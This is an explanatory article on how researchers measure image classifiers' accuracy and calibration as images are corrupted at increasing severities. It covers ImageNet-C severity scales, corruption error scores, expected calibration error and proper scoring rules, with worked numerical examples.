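# Measuring accuracy and calibration under increasing corruption, and how much the results vary

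## Confidence, calibration and shifted data

Image classifiers usually do well on test pictures that resemble their training pictures and worse on poor ones, such as photographs taken in fog, through a dirty lens or from a moving car. To measure the drop, researchers take a test set with known labels, damage the images by computer at several strengths, and run the same model on every version. For each strength, they plot the share of answers that are right and the gap between that share and the probabilities the model gave its answers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a widely used set of damaged images for measuring accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) used those images to test the probabilities as well.

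Measurements of accuracy and calibration under increasing corruption vary a good deal between types of corruption and between trained copies of the same model. Understanding them requires a few terms from machine learning and elementary statistics.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a network that sorts pictures into cats, foxes and dogs gives one photograph the scores 4, 2.4 and 1. Softmax turns these into 80%, 16% and 4%. The network's answer is "cat", the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, 80%.

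Accuracy is the share of answers that match the correct label. A single answer has a confidence, but only a set of answers has an accuracy between 0 and 100%, so any comparison of the two needs many inputs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the test this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. A model that passes at every level of confidence is perfectly calibrated. In symbols,

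P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the class the model chose, Y is the correct class and P̂ is the confidence.

Suppose the network answers 100 photographs with 80% confidence each and gets 60 right. It is overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. If it got 95 right, it would be underconfident. One network can have both faults, for instance if its answers at 90% confidence are right less than 90% of the time and its answers at 50% confidence are right more than 50% of the time. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ranks overconfidence as worse because it gives users a false sense of security. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual one-number summary, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

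Good calibration does not imply good accuracy, or the reverse. A classifier that always picks the same one of two equally common classes, with 50% confidence, is perfectly calibrated because it is right half the time, but it is useless. More generally, as Valdenegro-Toro points out, a model that gives every answer the same confidence has no calibration error if that confidence equals its overall accuracy, but the confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calibration scores should therefore be reported with accuracy scores.

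Some researchers object to calling the softmax output "confidence". Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that people often misread it as confidence, since a network can return a probability close to 1 for an input far from anything in its training data. Most work on calibration uses the word for the number itself, without assuming that it is reliable, and measuring calibration is a way to test whether it is.

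### When the data change

Guo and colleagues assumed that their training, validation and test data came from the same distribution, meaning that one process had generated all three, with the same mix of easy and hard cases. This assumption often fails outside the laboratory. Snoek and Nado (2020), who co-wrote the 2019 benchmark paper, give examples in a blog post with the same title, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They mention camera lenses that blur and sensors that degrade. They also cite models for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, whose accuracy varied widely on data from hospitals that had supplied no training data, partly because the hospitals took and processed the images in subtly different ways. Any such difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is a distribution shift.

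Corruption tests deal with one kind, covariate shift, in which the inputs change while their relation to the correct label stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.) Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state it as two conditions:

P_s(X) ≠ P_t(X) and P_s(Y | X) = P_t(Y | X).

Here X is the input, Y the label, *s* the source data used to train and calibrate the model, and *t* the target data used to test it. In a corruption test, the experimenter meets the second condition by keeping the clean image's label, since a cat in fog is still a cat. At the strongest settings this is partly a convention, because enough blur can make the picture unrecognisable.

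Data can also change through label shift and concept shift, which blurring a test set does not imitate. In a label shift, the mix of correct answers changes while the inputs look the same. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the likely cause of a cough was different than before. In a concept shift, the labels change meaning, as when one region's word for a soft drink means something else elsewhere.

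Inputs that belong to no known class are a separate problem. Snoek and Nado give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. Every answer it can give is wrong, so there is no accuracy to compare with its confidence. A tester can only check whether the probabilities are suitably spread out. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting such inputs, calls the appearance of new classes semantic shift and distinguishes it from covariate shift, where known classes look different because of lighting, style or image quality.

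Terminology varies between papers, especially the meaning of "out-of-distribution". Ovadia and colleagues at one point apply it to any test data from a changed distribution, including blurred images of a class the model knows, such as cats. *COOkeD* counts such images as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* covers both covariate shift and new classes under its title, and Valdenegro-Toro allows covariate shift to include new classes. When a paper reports results "out of distribution", it is worth checking whether the correct answer was among the model's options.

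Adversarial examples, like corruptions, leave the correct label unchanged, but the change is chosen to fool the model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes them as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the average probability of a right answer over a set of corruptions, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability of a right answer that any change within a small size limit can produce. An attacker tailors the change to the classifier, while fog doesn't depend on the classifier, so a good score on foggy images is no evidence of resistance to attack.

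### What one would want under shift

Accuracy normally falls as the images get worse, and confidence should fall with it. Ovadia and colleagues write that a model with good calibration on its original data would ideally stay well calibrated on shifted data, so that whoever uses the output can take the growing uncertainty into account.

Suppose a network is right on 90% of clean images, with an average confidence of 90%, but on only 60% of foggy ones. If its average confidence on foggy images also drops to about 60%, and confidence matches accuracy at every confidence level, the network is less useful but still calibrated. An operator who sends every answer below 70% confidence to a human will then send many more, as they should. If average confidence stays around 85%, the same rule lets most of the new errors through.

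Covariate shift does not necessarily worsen calibration. Dong and colleagues prove that calibration carries over from source to target exactly when, among inputs that receive the same predicted probabilities, the average true probability of each class is the same before and after the shift. In their example, the input is a single number, x. The true probability of class 1 is 1 − 0.5|x|, and the model predicts 1 − 0.25x². The model is overconfident at both x = 1 and x = −1, where it predicts 75% but the true probability is 50%. If the inputs shift so that they centre on 0.5 instead of −0.5, the model's calibration error stays exactly the same because both curves are symmetrical around zero.

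This is a toy case, and photographs do not have this symmetry. The theorem still means that we cannot infer a drop in calibration under blur or fog from the shift alone or from the drop in accuracy, so we have to measure it.

Models that answer in sentences raise a similar problem, but they generate their stated confidence as text, and it need not match any softmax output. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an example from Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025), who asked the AI model Claude where a photograph of the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto was taken. Claude named the bridge when shown the original image. As the researchers blurred the image, its answer changed to "Kyoto, Japan" and then to Lake Como in Italy. Its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% throughout. One photograph is not enough to establish how well a model is calibrated, but this example shows the failure that tests over many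 images are meant to detect.

### Three methods that change a model's confidence

Three methods recur in studies of calibration under shift.

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to calibration, divides all the raw scores by one constant, the temperature, which the researcher fits on held-out data. With a temperature of 2, the cat photograph's scores of 4, 2.4 and 1 become 2, 1.2 and 0.5, and its probabilities become 60%, 27% and 13%. The answer is still "cat", and the confidence matches the accuracy of a network that gets 60 out of 100 such answers right.

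A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately on the same data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks as a default in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. If three of the five give "cat" a probability of 90% and the other two give it 20%, the ensemble gives it 62%, so disagreement among the networks lowers the confidence.

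Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each step. In Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani continue to use dropout after training. They pass the same input through the network several times, with different units switched off, and average the outputs.

Temperature scaling needs only one network and a quick fit, but the constant it uses to adjust confidence is fitted to held-out data and may not suit blurred images. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network but many passes per input, and because each pass is random, two tests of the same network on the same images can give slightly different scores.

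### Runs and seeds

Training also involves chance, because the program sets a network's starting weights at random and shuffles the training examples. Its random numbers come from a generator that produces a fixed sequence from one starting number, the seed. A different seed gives different starting weights and a different order of examples, and so a different trained network. A run is one complete training of a model, and runs of the same recipe differ only in their seed.

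Deep ensembles depend on these differences. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random starting weights and random shuffling were enough to make an ensemble work well, without giving each member a different portion of the data. According to Valdenegro-Toro, the members reach different solutions, usually with very similar accuracy or very similar values of the error that training minimises. Two networks with such similar averages can still make mistakes on different pictures.

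### Median, quartiles and box plots

A test with many corruption types or many runs yields a list of scores where a reader would like one. Suppose a network's accuracies on seven corruption types, all at the same strength, are, in order,

34%, 52%, 61%, 70%, 74%, 78% and 88%.

The median is the middle value, 70%. The mean is lower, about 65%, because the worst score, 34%, pulls it down. If that score fell to 5%, the mean would drop to about 61% and the median would stay the same.

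Quartiles divide the ordered list into quarters. One common rule leaves out the median and takes the median of each remaining half, which gives a lower quartile of 52% and an upper quartile of 78%. The distance between them, 26 points, is the interquartile range. Another common rule interpolates between neighbouring values and gives 56.5% and 76%, a range of 19.5 points. The choice of rule hardly matters with thousands of values, but with these seven it changes the range by a quarter, so a careful author states which rule was used.

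A box plot shows these numbers. The box runs from the lower quartile to the upper quartile, a line across it marks the median, and lines called whiskers extend from both ends. In the charts of Ovadia and colleagues, the whiskers reach the lowest and highest values, here 34% and 88%. Many other authors end the whiskers at the most extreme values within 1.5 box lengths of the box and plot anything beyond as separate dots.

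The drawing doesn't show which corruption type produced which score. It also looks the same whether the seven numbers come from seven corruption types, seven runs or seven repeated tests of one network, so readers need the caption to know what varied. This can differ even within one paper. In Ovadia and colleagues' paper, the boxes for photographs span 16 corruption types, while the shaded bands around the curves for handwritten digits show the standard error over ten runs.

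## How corruption is graded, and what graceful degradation means

A test under increasing corruption needs a list of corruption types and a scale for their strength. Many studies of image classifiers take both from ImageNet-C, the dataset that Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, or imitate its design. Its levels rank each type of corruption by strength, but the same level of two types, such as fog and blur, is not equally hard. The steps between levels are also uneven, so the shape of an accuracy curve depends partly on the scale used.

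### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its standard test has 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the 50,000 validation images, which networks do not train on, and used a computer to apply 15 types of corruption to them. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 conditions and 3.75 million corrupted images. The 15 types fall into four groups, and each group has one additional type that developers can use to check a method before the final test.

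| Group | Types in the test | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most corruption types imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise resembles the grain in photos taken in poor light, and zoom blur is what a camera records when it moves quickly towards an object. Where possible, the damage also varies within a severity level. For example, the program generates a different fog cloud for each image, so regenerating the clouds would slightly change a model's score. The finished images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so those in the Gaussian noise set also have slight compression damage.

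Hendrycks and Dietterich also made smaller versions of the dataset, including CIFAR-10-C. It applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Ovadia and colleagues tested on both datasets. Their box plots cover 16 corruption types, at least one of which is not in the main list of 15.

The code released with the datasets shows what a severity level does. For Gaussian noise, the program puts every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The severity sets the standard deviation of that curve, which is the typical size of the error:

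| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

On ImageNet-C, each severity step makes the noise about one and a half times as strong. On CIFAR-10-C, the last two steps add only 0.01 each, and its strongest level is weaker than ImageNet-C's second level. A result "at severity 5" therefore means little without the name of the dataset.

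Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test's corruption types, and to state clearly if they do. They permit training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and standard techniques such as cropping and mirroring. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) show that training on the test's corruptions can make a network look far more robust than it would be against unfamiliar ones. They corrupted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in 31 ways, and a small network trained on clean digits classified 90.4% of the corrupted ones correctly on average. Further training on all 31 corruptions raised this to 98.0%. When they instead trained on 30 and tested on the one left out, the average was only 91.7%.

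### Scales for other kinds of data

Ovadia and colleagues also graded shifts in data other than photographs. They rotated handwritten digits in steps of 15 degrees, up to 180. An angle has a clearer physical meaning than "severity 3", but a larger angle does not always make a digit harder to read. An 8 turned upside down looks like an ordinary 8 again, so it is easier to read than an 8 on its side. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and a network that answers "9" is marked wrong only because the label is still 6.

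In another of their tests, a model uses a row of data to predict whether a user will click on an online advertisement. Each row has 13 numbers and 26 categorical entries, each of which is one of many possible codes. The researchers replaced each categorical entry with a random one at a probability that they raised step by step. At 50%, about 13 entries in a typical row are scrambled. Equal steps scramble equal numbers of entries on average, but they may not remove equal amounts of information, because some entries are more useful for prediction than others. The result is also hard to check by eye, whereas anyone can see whether a cat in a foggy image is still recognisable.

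### What a severity level measures

Severity levels rank the strength of a corruption within one type, so fog at severity 4 is thicker than fog at severity 3, but different types at the same severity can differ in difficulty. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Hendrycks and Dietterich used as their baseline, misclassified 81.9% of foggy images on average over the five severities, 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, misclassified about 54% of the foggy images and 32% of those with altered brightness. A curve that averages all types at each severity therefore mixes easy conditions with very hard ones, and its height depends on which types are included.

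Measuring how much each corruption level changes the image can make levels more comparable. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*. They studied classifiers that first score an image for named concepts and then choose a class from those scores, so that a person can inspect the reasons for an answer. They tested these on four corruption types from the standard benchmark and six new ones that imitate sensor faults, such as dead pixels and missing scan lines. The new types had no established levels, so the researchers set them using two measures of image similarity.

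Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the average squared difference between the pixels of the clean and the damaged image. For colour values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(average squared difference),

in decibels. A typical error of 0.1 per colour value gives 20 decibels, and lower numbers mean more damage. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast instead. It equals 1 for identical images.

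Zhang and colleagues computed both measures on 500 images per dataset before they tested any model. They required every level to be worse than the one before, and aimed for about 25 decibels at severity 1, falling to 12–14 decibels and an SSIM of 0.30–0.40 at severity 5. The table lists some of the resulting ImageNet conditions alongside the accuracy of DCBM, one of their models, which gets 70% of clean images right. All the results come from a single trained model, so the rows differ by condition and not by run.

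| Condition | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch masking, severity 1 | 24.6 | 0.97 | 65% |
| JPEG compression, severity 5 | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Fog, severity 5 | 12.2 | 0.47 | 28% |
| Structured dropout, severity 5 | 12.2 | 0.28 | 38% |
| Patch masking, severity 5 | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47% |

Patch masking covers part of the image with a block, and structured dropout blanks pixels on a regular grid. Mild patch masking and severe JPEG compression have almost the same PSNR, yet the model's accuracy is 65% under the patch masking and 24% under the JPEG compression. A large block changes many pixels drastically but leaves the rest of the object intact, while noise degrades the whole image slightly. SSIM does better on that pair, but for fog and structured dropout, the condition with the higher SSIM has the lower accuracy.

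Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that corruption types can differ in difficulty at the same severity, and note that their own corruptions at severity 5 are often harsher than the standard ones. This is true when harshness is measured by PSNR, but DCBM was more accurate on the new corruptions on ImageNet. Its accuracy at severity 5 averages 33% over the six new types and 18% over the four standard ones.

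Their measurements also show that severity steps can be uneven within a corruption type. For motion blur on CIFAR-10-C, severities 3 and 4 have the same PSNR (22.7), SSIM (0.79) and accuracy (79%). The accuracy curve is flat between these two levels because the blur hardly changes, so the flat stretch isn't evidence about the model.

Other similarity measures would give other scales. Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020), in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, converted the levels of ImageNet-C into equivalent amounts of Gaussian noise. For each corrupted image, they found the amount of noise that would lower the clean image's similarity score as much as the corruption did. This amount depended on the measure. Fog was equivalent to less noise under LPIPS, which uses features from a trained classifier, than under two measures that don't. The paper points out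 that fog is obvious even at the lowest level, while the object in it stays recognisable. A measure of visible change should therefore react strongly to fog even though a good classifier should not.

Some researchers grade corruption by judgement. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) uses mild, moderate and strong levels of Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and blur. The noise levels were chosen through preliminary experiments so that the three types looked about equally damaging, but they may not be equally difficult for a network.

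### When the object disappears

At the top of the scale, corruption can erase the object completely. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their range as running "from negligible to pulverizing". If nobody could recognise the object, a wrong answer isn't evidence of a weakness in the network.

Mu and Gilmer avoided this problem by giving each of the 15 corruption types in their final benchmark a single severity, strong enough to cause errors in networks but mild enough for people to read the digit. They checked the images by eye. With only one severity, accuracy can't be plotted against severity. Difficulty still varied between types. Their small network got 98% of the digits with shot noise right, but only 56% of those shifted sideways or up and down.

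In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) test a new kind of network layer on nine levels of noise. The first five match the standard benchmark, and the rest continue towards pure noise, where no model can beat guessing. Including the higher levels shows where a method stops working, but it also makes the average depend on how many hopeless levels the tester has added. Cohen and Gilmore report the gain over severities 1–5 separately from the gain over 1–9, so the more familiar number is still available.

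Human accuracy gives a reference for how much information about the object survives corruption. If people recognise 95% of the images in some condition and a network recognises 50%, the images still contain information that the network fails to use. If people also recognise only 50%, the network may be doing as well as can be expected. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, compared people and networks under Gaussian noise and blur. Their human subjects averaged 92.9% on clean images. As the distortion grew, people lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while networks lost it faster under noise. Noise and blur levels that are equally hard for people would therefore not be equally hard for these networks. Human results also need checking. Dodge and Karam excluded one participant who got only 8% of the clean images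 right.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected human results on a larger scale, from 7,718 participants across 14 corruption types. Varying the corruption strength continuously, instead of using a few fixed levels, exposed weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed. The gap between networks and people was also larger than earlier work had suggested. A test with five fixed levels samples only five points in a continuous range, so it can miss failures between or beyond them.

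### Graceful degradation and corruption error

A model degrades gracefully if its performance falls gradually as its input gets worse, without collapsing at a moderate level of corruption. Researchers also use the phrase for a model that loses little performance overall. These properties are separate, because a model can lose a little performance suddenly or a lot gradually. The standard scores for ImageNet-C measure only the size of the loss.

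Hendrycks and Dietterich start from the error rate, which is 100% minus accuracy. Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate at severity *s* of corruption type *c*, and let A(s, c) be AlexNet's. The corruption error for that type is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ A(s, c),

where both sums run over the five severities. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the fact that some types are harder than others. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. AlexNet itself scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

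Relative corruption error counts only the errors that corruption adds to those on clean images:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(s, c) − A(clean)].

Its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich published these figures, all in per cent:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
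| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 beats AlexNet on mCE but does slightly worse on relative mCE. JPEG compression shows how this can happen. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 60.7% of the compressed images and ResNet-50 about 46.6%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 77%. But compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17.2 points, from 43.5% on clean images, while it raises ResNet-50's by about 22.7 points, from 23.9%. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is therefore 132%.

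From such figures, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the better mCE mostly reflected better overall accuracy. Larger networks such as ResNeXt-101 did improve on both scores. Later changes in training also helped ResNet-50. One such version has an mCE of 53.6%, according to a leaderboard from the dataset's documentation reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. Its clean error is 24.2%, almost the same as the original's, so better accuracy on clean images cannot explain the gain.

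Relative mCE can be low for a model with poor clean accuracy because its error has little room to rise. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is zero, far better than that of any network in the table. Its mCE would be about 129%. Relative mCE also gives great weight to corruption types that barely raise AlexNet's error. Brightness adds only 13 points to AlexNet's error and impulse noise adds nearly 49, so one extra point of error on brightness raises a network's relative score almost four times as much as one on impulse noise.

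The same disagreement appears in other tasks. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) tests models that outline camouflaged animals and other objects, using eight corruption types at five severities. The Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the marked area overlaps the true one. SINet-v2 has the highest average on corrupted images, 0.644 against 0.632 for Sayem's own model, RobustCODLite. But RobustCODLite keeps 92.3% of its clean score, against 87.7% for SINet-v2, because its clean score is lower. RobustCODLite was also trained on all eight corruption types at severities 1 to 4, which the rules of ImageNet-C discourage. Without that training, it keeps 86.5%, slightly less than SINet-v2, so its advantage is not evidence that it would handle new kinds of corruption better.

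### Steady and sudden decline

Suppose two networks both get 92% of clean images right. As fog thickens from severity 1 to severity 5, the accuracies of one are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%. Those of the other are 90, 89, 88, 60 and 23%. Both average 70%, so they have the same corruption error and the same relative corruption error. Only the first declines steadily. Other summaries separate them to different degrees:

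| Summary | Steady network | Late-falling network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Slope of the best-fitting line | −10 points per level | −16.3 points per level |
| Area under the curve, divided by its width | 70% | 73.4% |
| Largest single drop | 10 points | 37 points |
| Worst condition | 50% | 23% |

A slope is a useful summary only when the curve is roughly straight. It describes the steady network perfectly. For the late-falling network, the best-fitting straight line starts at an impossible accuracy of 102.6% and shows neither the flat stretch nor the collapse.

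The area under the curve is the average height of the straight lines joining neighbouring points. This gives the first and last levels half the weight of the others, so it slightly favours a network whose worst result comes at the last level. It is nearly the same as the mean and no better at revealing a sudden drop.

The largest single drop shows where the collapse happens, here between severities 4 and 5, but doesn't describe the rest of the curve. Accuracy in the worst condition is easy to understand and matters when failures have serious consequences, but it depends heavily on how extreme the tester has made the last level. It also doesn't show how accuracy declined. A network that falls to 50% at severity 2 and stays there has the same worst-condition accuracy as the steady network.

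Which network is better depends on the images it will process. In light and moderate fog, the late-falling network is more accurate, by 18 points at severity 3. In thick fog it is much worse, and an operator monitoring its accuracy gets almost no warning as the fog thickens. The steady network makes more errors in lighter fog, but its gradual decline shows that conditions are getting harder. No single number captures this tradeoff, so it is best to show the whole curve and report the largest drop and the result for the worst condition alongside the average.

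Real models show similar contrasts. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that DCBM's accuracy under JPEG compression fell from 84% at severity 1 to 77, 75, 71 and 66% at severities 2 to 5. Under salt-and-pepper noise, it fell from 93% to 87, 78, 64 and 44%. The averages are close (75% and 73%), but accuracy at severity 5 differs by 22 points.

Accuracy can also appear to collapse because the severity levels are unevenly spaced. Under structured dropout, DCBM's accuracy falls from 92% at severity 1 to 88, 73, 54 and 23% at severities 2 to 5, with the largest drop at the end. But the share of blanked pixels doubles at every level, from 1/64 to 1/4. For each additional percentage point of pixels blanked, accuracy falls by about 2.6 points in the first step, 4.8 in the second, 3.0 in the third and 2.5 in the last. Relative to the share of blanked pixels, accuracy therefore falls fastest between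 severities 2 and 3 and doesn't collapse at the end.

With fog on CIFAR-10, by contrast, accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, 91%, 87% and then 74% as severity increases. The last step lowers accuracy by 13 points, compared with 4 in the step before, although it lowers PSNR by about as much (1.5 decibels). SSIM falls somewhat more in the last step, by 0.13 compared with 0.09. As far as these measures can detect, uneven spacing between severity levels explains only part of the larger drop in accuracy.

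Claims of a sudden decline are therefore worth checking against the results at each severity. Sayem writes that two models, PFNet and ZoomNet, drop sharply under blur between severities 3 and 4, and suggests that texture-based features stop being useful at that point. The motion blur results do not support the claim of a sharp drop. PFNet's Dice score falls from 0.625 at severity 1 to 0.439 at severity 5, in steps of 0.050, 0.046, 0.047 and 0.043. ZoomNet loses 0.059 between severities 2 and 3 and the same again between 3 and 4. The blur lengthens by two pixels at each level, so uneven increases in blur aren't masking a sharp drop. There may have been one under Gaussian blur, but the paper reports only the average over all five severities for that type, which can't show whether there was.

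## How to measure calibration along a sweep

An accuracy curve doesn't show whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. To find out, researchers compute a calibration score, most often expected calibration error (ECE), at every severity. ECE is easy to interpret, but a useless model can get a perfect ECE. On a finite test set, a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero, and the size of this excess changes with severity, which can distort the shape of the ECE curve.

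### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, a tester sorts the model's answers into M bins by confidence. In each bin, conf(B_m) is the average confidence and acc(B_m) is the share of right answers. Then

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin *m* and *n* is the total number of answers. Many papers use 15 bins. The weights keep a bin with three images from counting as much as a bin with 3,000. Valdenegro-Toro also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. It suits applications where one badly miscalibrated range of confidence could do serious harm, but a nearly empty bin can produce a large gap by chance.

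Suppose a model is overconfident in every bin. Every gap is then conf(B_m) − acc(B_m), and the weighted sum simplifies to

ECE = mean confidence − accuracy.

If the model gets 93% of clean images right with a mean confidence of 95%, its ECE is 0.02. If it gets 55% right at severity 5 with a mean confidence of 80%, its ECE there is 0.25. Confidence fell by 15 points but accuracy fell by 38, and the 23-point difference is the rise in ECE. Plotting mean confidence and accuracy on the same axes shows these changes and whether the model is over- or underconfident, which ECE doesn't show.

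The shortcut fails when a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others. Suppose half of its answers have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have 50% confidence and are right 60% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but the ECE is 0.10. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE but can be much smaller.

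ECE also leaves out the probabilities of the classes the model did not choose. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnostic system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. A doctor would want the 10% to be accurate too. The paper therefore also uses a marginal calibration error, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies for each class separately.

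A more serious problem is that a useless model can be perfectly calibrated, as with the earlier classifier that always answers with 50% confidence. Ovadia and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, it would always give each class 10%, and its true calibration error would be zero, the best possible score, at every severity.

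### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

The Brier score and negative log-likelihood avoid this problem because they are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Both scores use the whole list of predicted probabilities, and neither needs bins. For one input,

Brier score = Σ (p_k − y_k)², summed over the classes *k*,

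negative log-likelihood = −ln(p_correct).

Here p_k is the predicted probability of class *k*, y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p_correct is the probability the model gave the correct class. Both scores are averaged over the inputs in a test set, and lower is better.

In the earlier example, a network gave a photograph probabilities of 80% for cat, 16% for fox and 4% for dog. If the photograph shows a cat, the Brier score is 0.04 + 0.0256 + 0.0016 = 0.067 and the negative log-likelihood is 0.22. If it shows a dog, the scores are 1.59 and 3.22. Ovadia and colleagues also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which makes it ten times smaller on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times smaller on ImageNet. Brier scores from different papers therefore can't be compared directly unless the papers use the same definition.

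The Brier score of a single prediction can't exceed 2, however confident the mistake, but negative log-likelihood has no upper limit. Suppose a model lowers the probability of the correct class from 1% to 0.01%, with one wrong class getting the rest in both cases. The Brier score barely moves, from 1.96 to 2.00, while the negative log-likelihood doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. That one image then adds as much to the total negative log-likelihood as 41 images whose correct class gets 80%. Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on very small probabilities as a drawback of log-likelihood, and insensitivity to the probabilities predicted for rare events as a drawback of the Brier score.

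Proper scores can also reveal differences that accuracy misses. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or shifted them sideways, the methods they compared had similar accuracy curves but clearly different Brier scores, mainly because they assigned different probabilities.

### What makes the Brier score rise

A Brier score can get worse because the probabilities are wrong or because they have become less informative. To separate the two, statisticians group together all inputs that receive the same predicted probabilities. Let w_g be the share of inputs in group *g*, p_gk the predicted probability of class *k* in that group, f_gk the actual frequency of the class there, and π_k its frequency in the whole test set. Then

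Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

with

reliability = Σ_g w_g Σ_k (p_gk − f_gk)²,

resolution = Σ_g w_g Σ_k (f_gk − π_k)²,

uncertainty = Σ_k π_k (1 − π_k).

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution measures how well the predictions separate inputs of different classes, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of classes, which is the same at every severity because corrupting the inputs doesn't change their labels. For ten equally common classes, uncertainty is 0.9.

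The next table applies the split to the overconfident model above. For simplicity, the example uses ten equally common classes, gives every answer the same confidence, and spreads both mistakes and leftover probability evenly over the other nine classes. The last column shows the model that gives every class 10%.

| | Clean | Severity 5 | Ignores the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 55% | 10% |
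| Confidence | 95% | 80% | 10% |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.0004 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.765 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Brier score | 0.135 | 0.744 | 0.9 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.41 | 1.84 | 2.30 |

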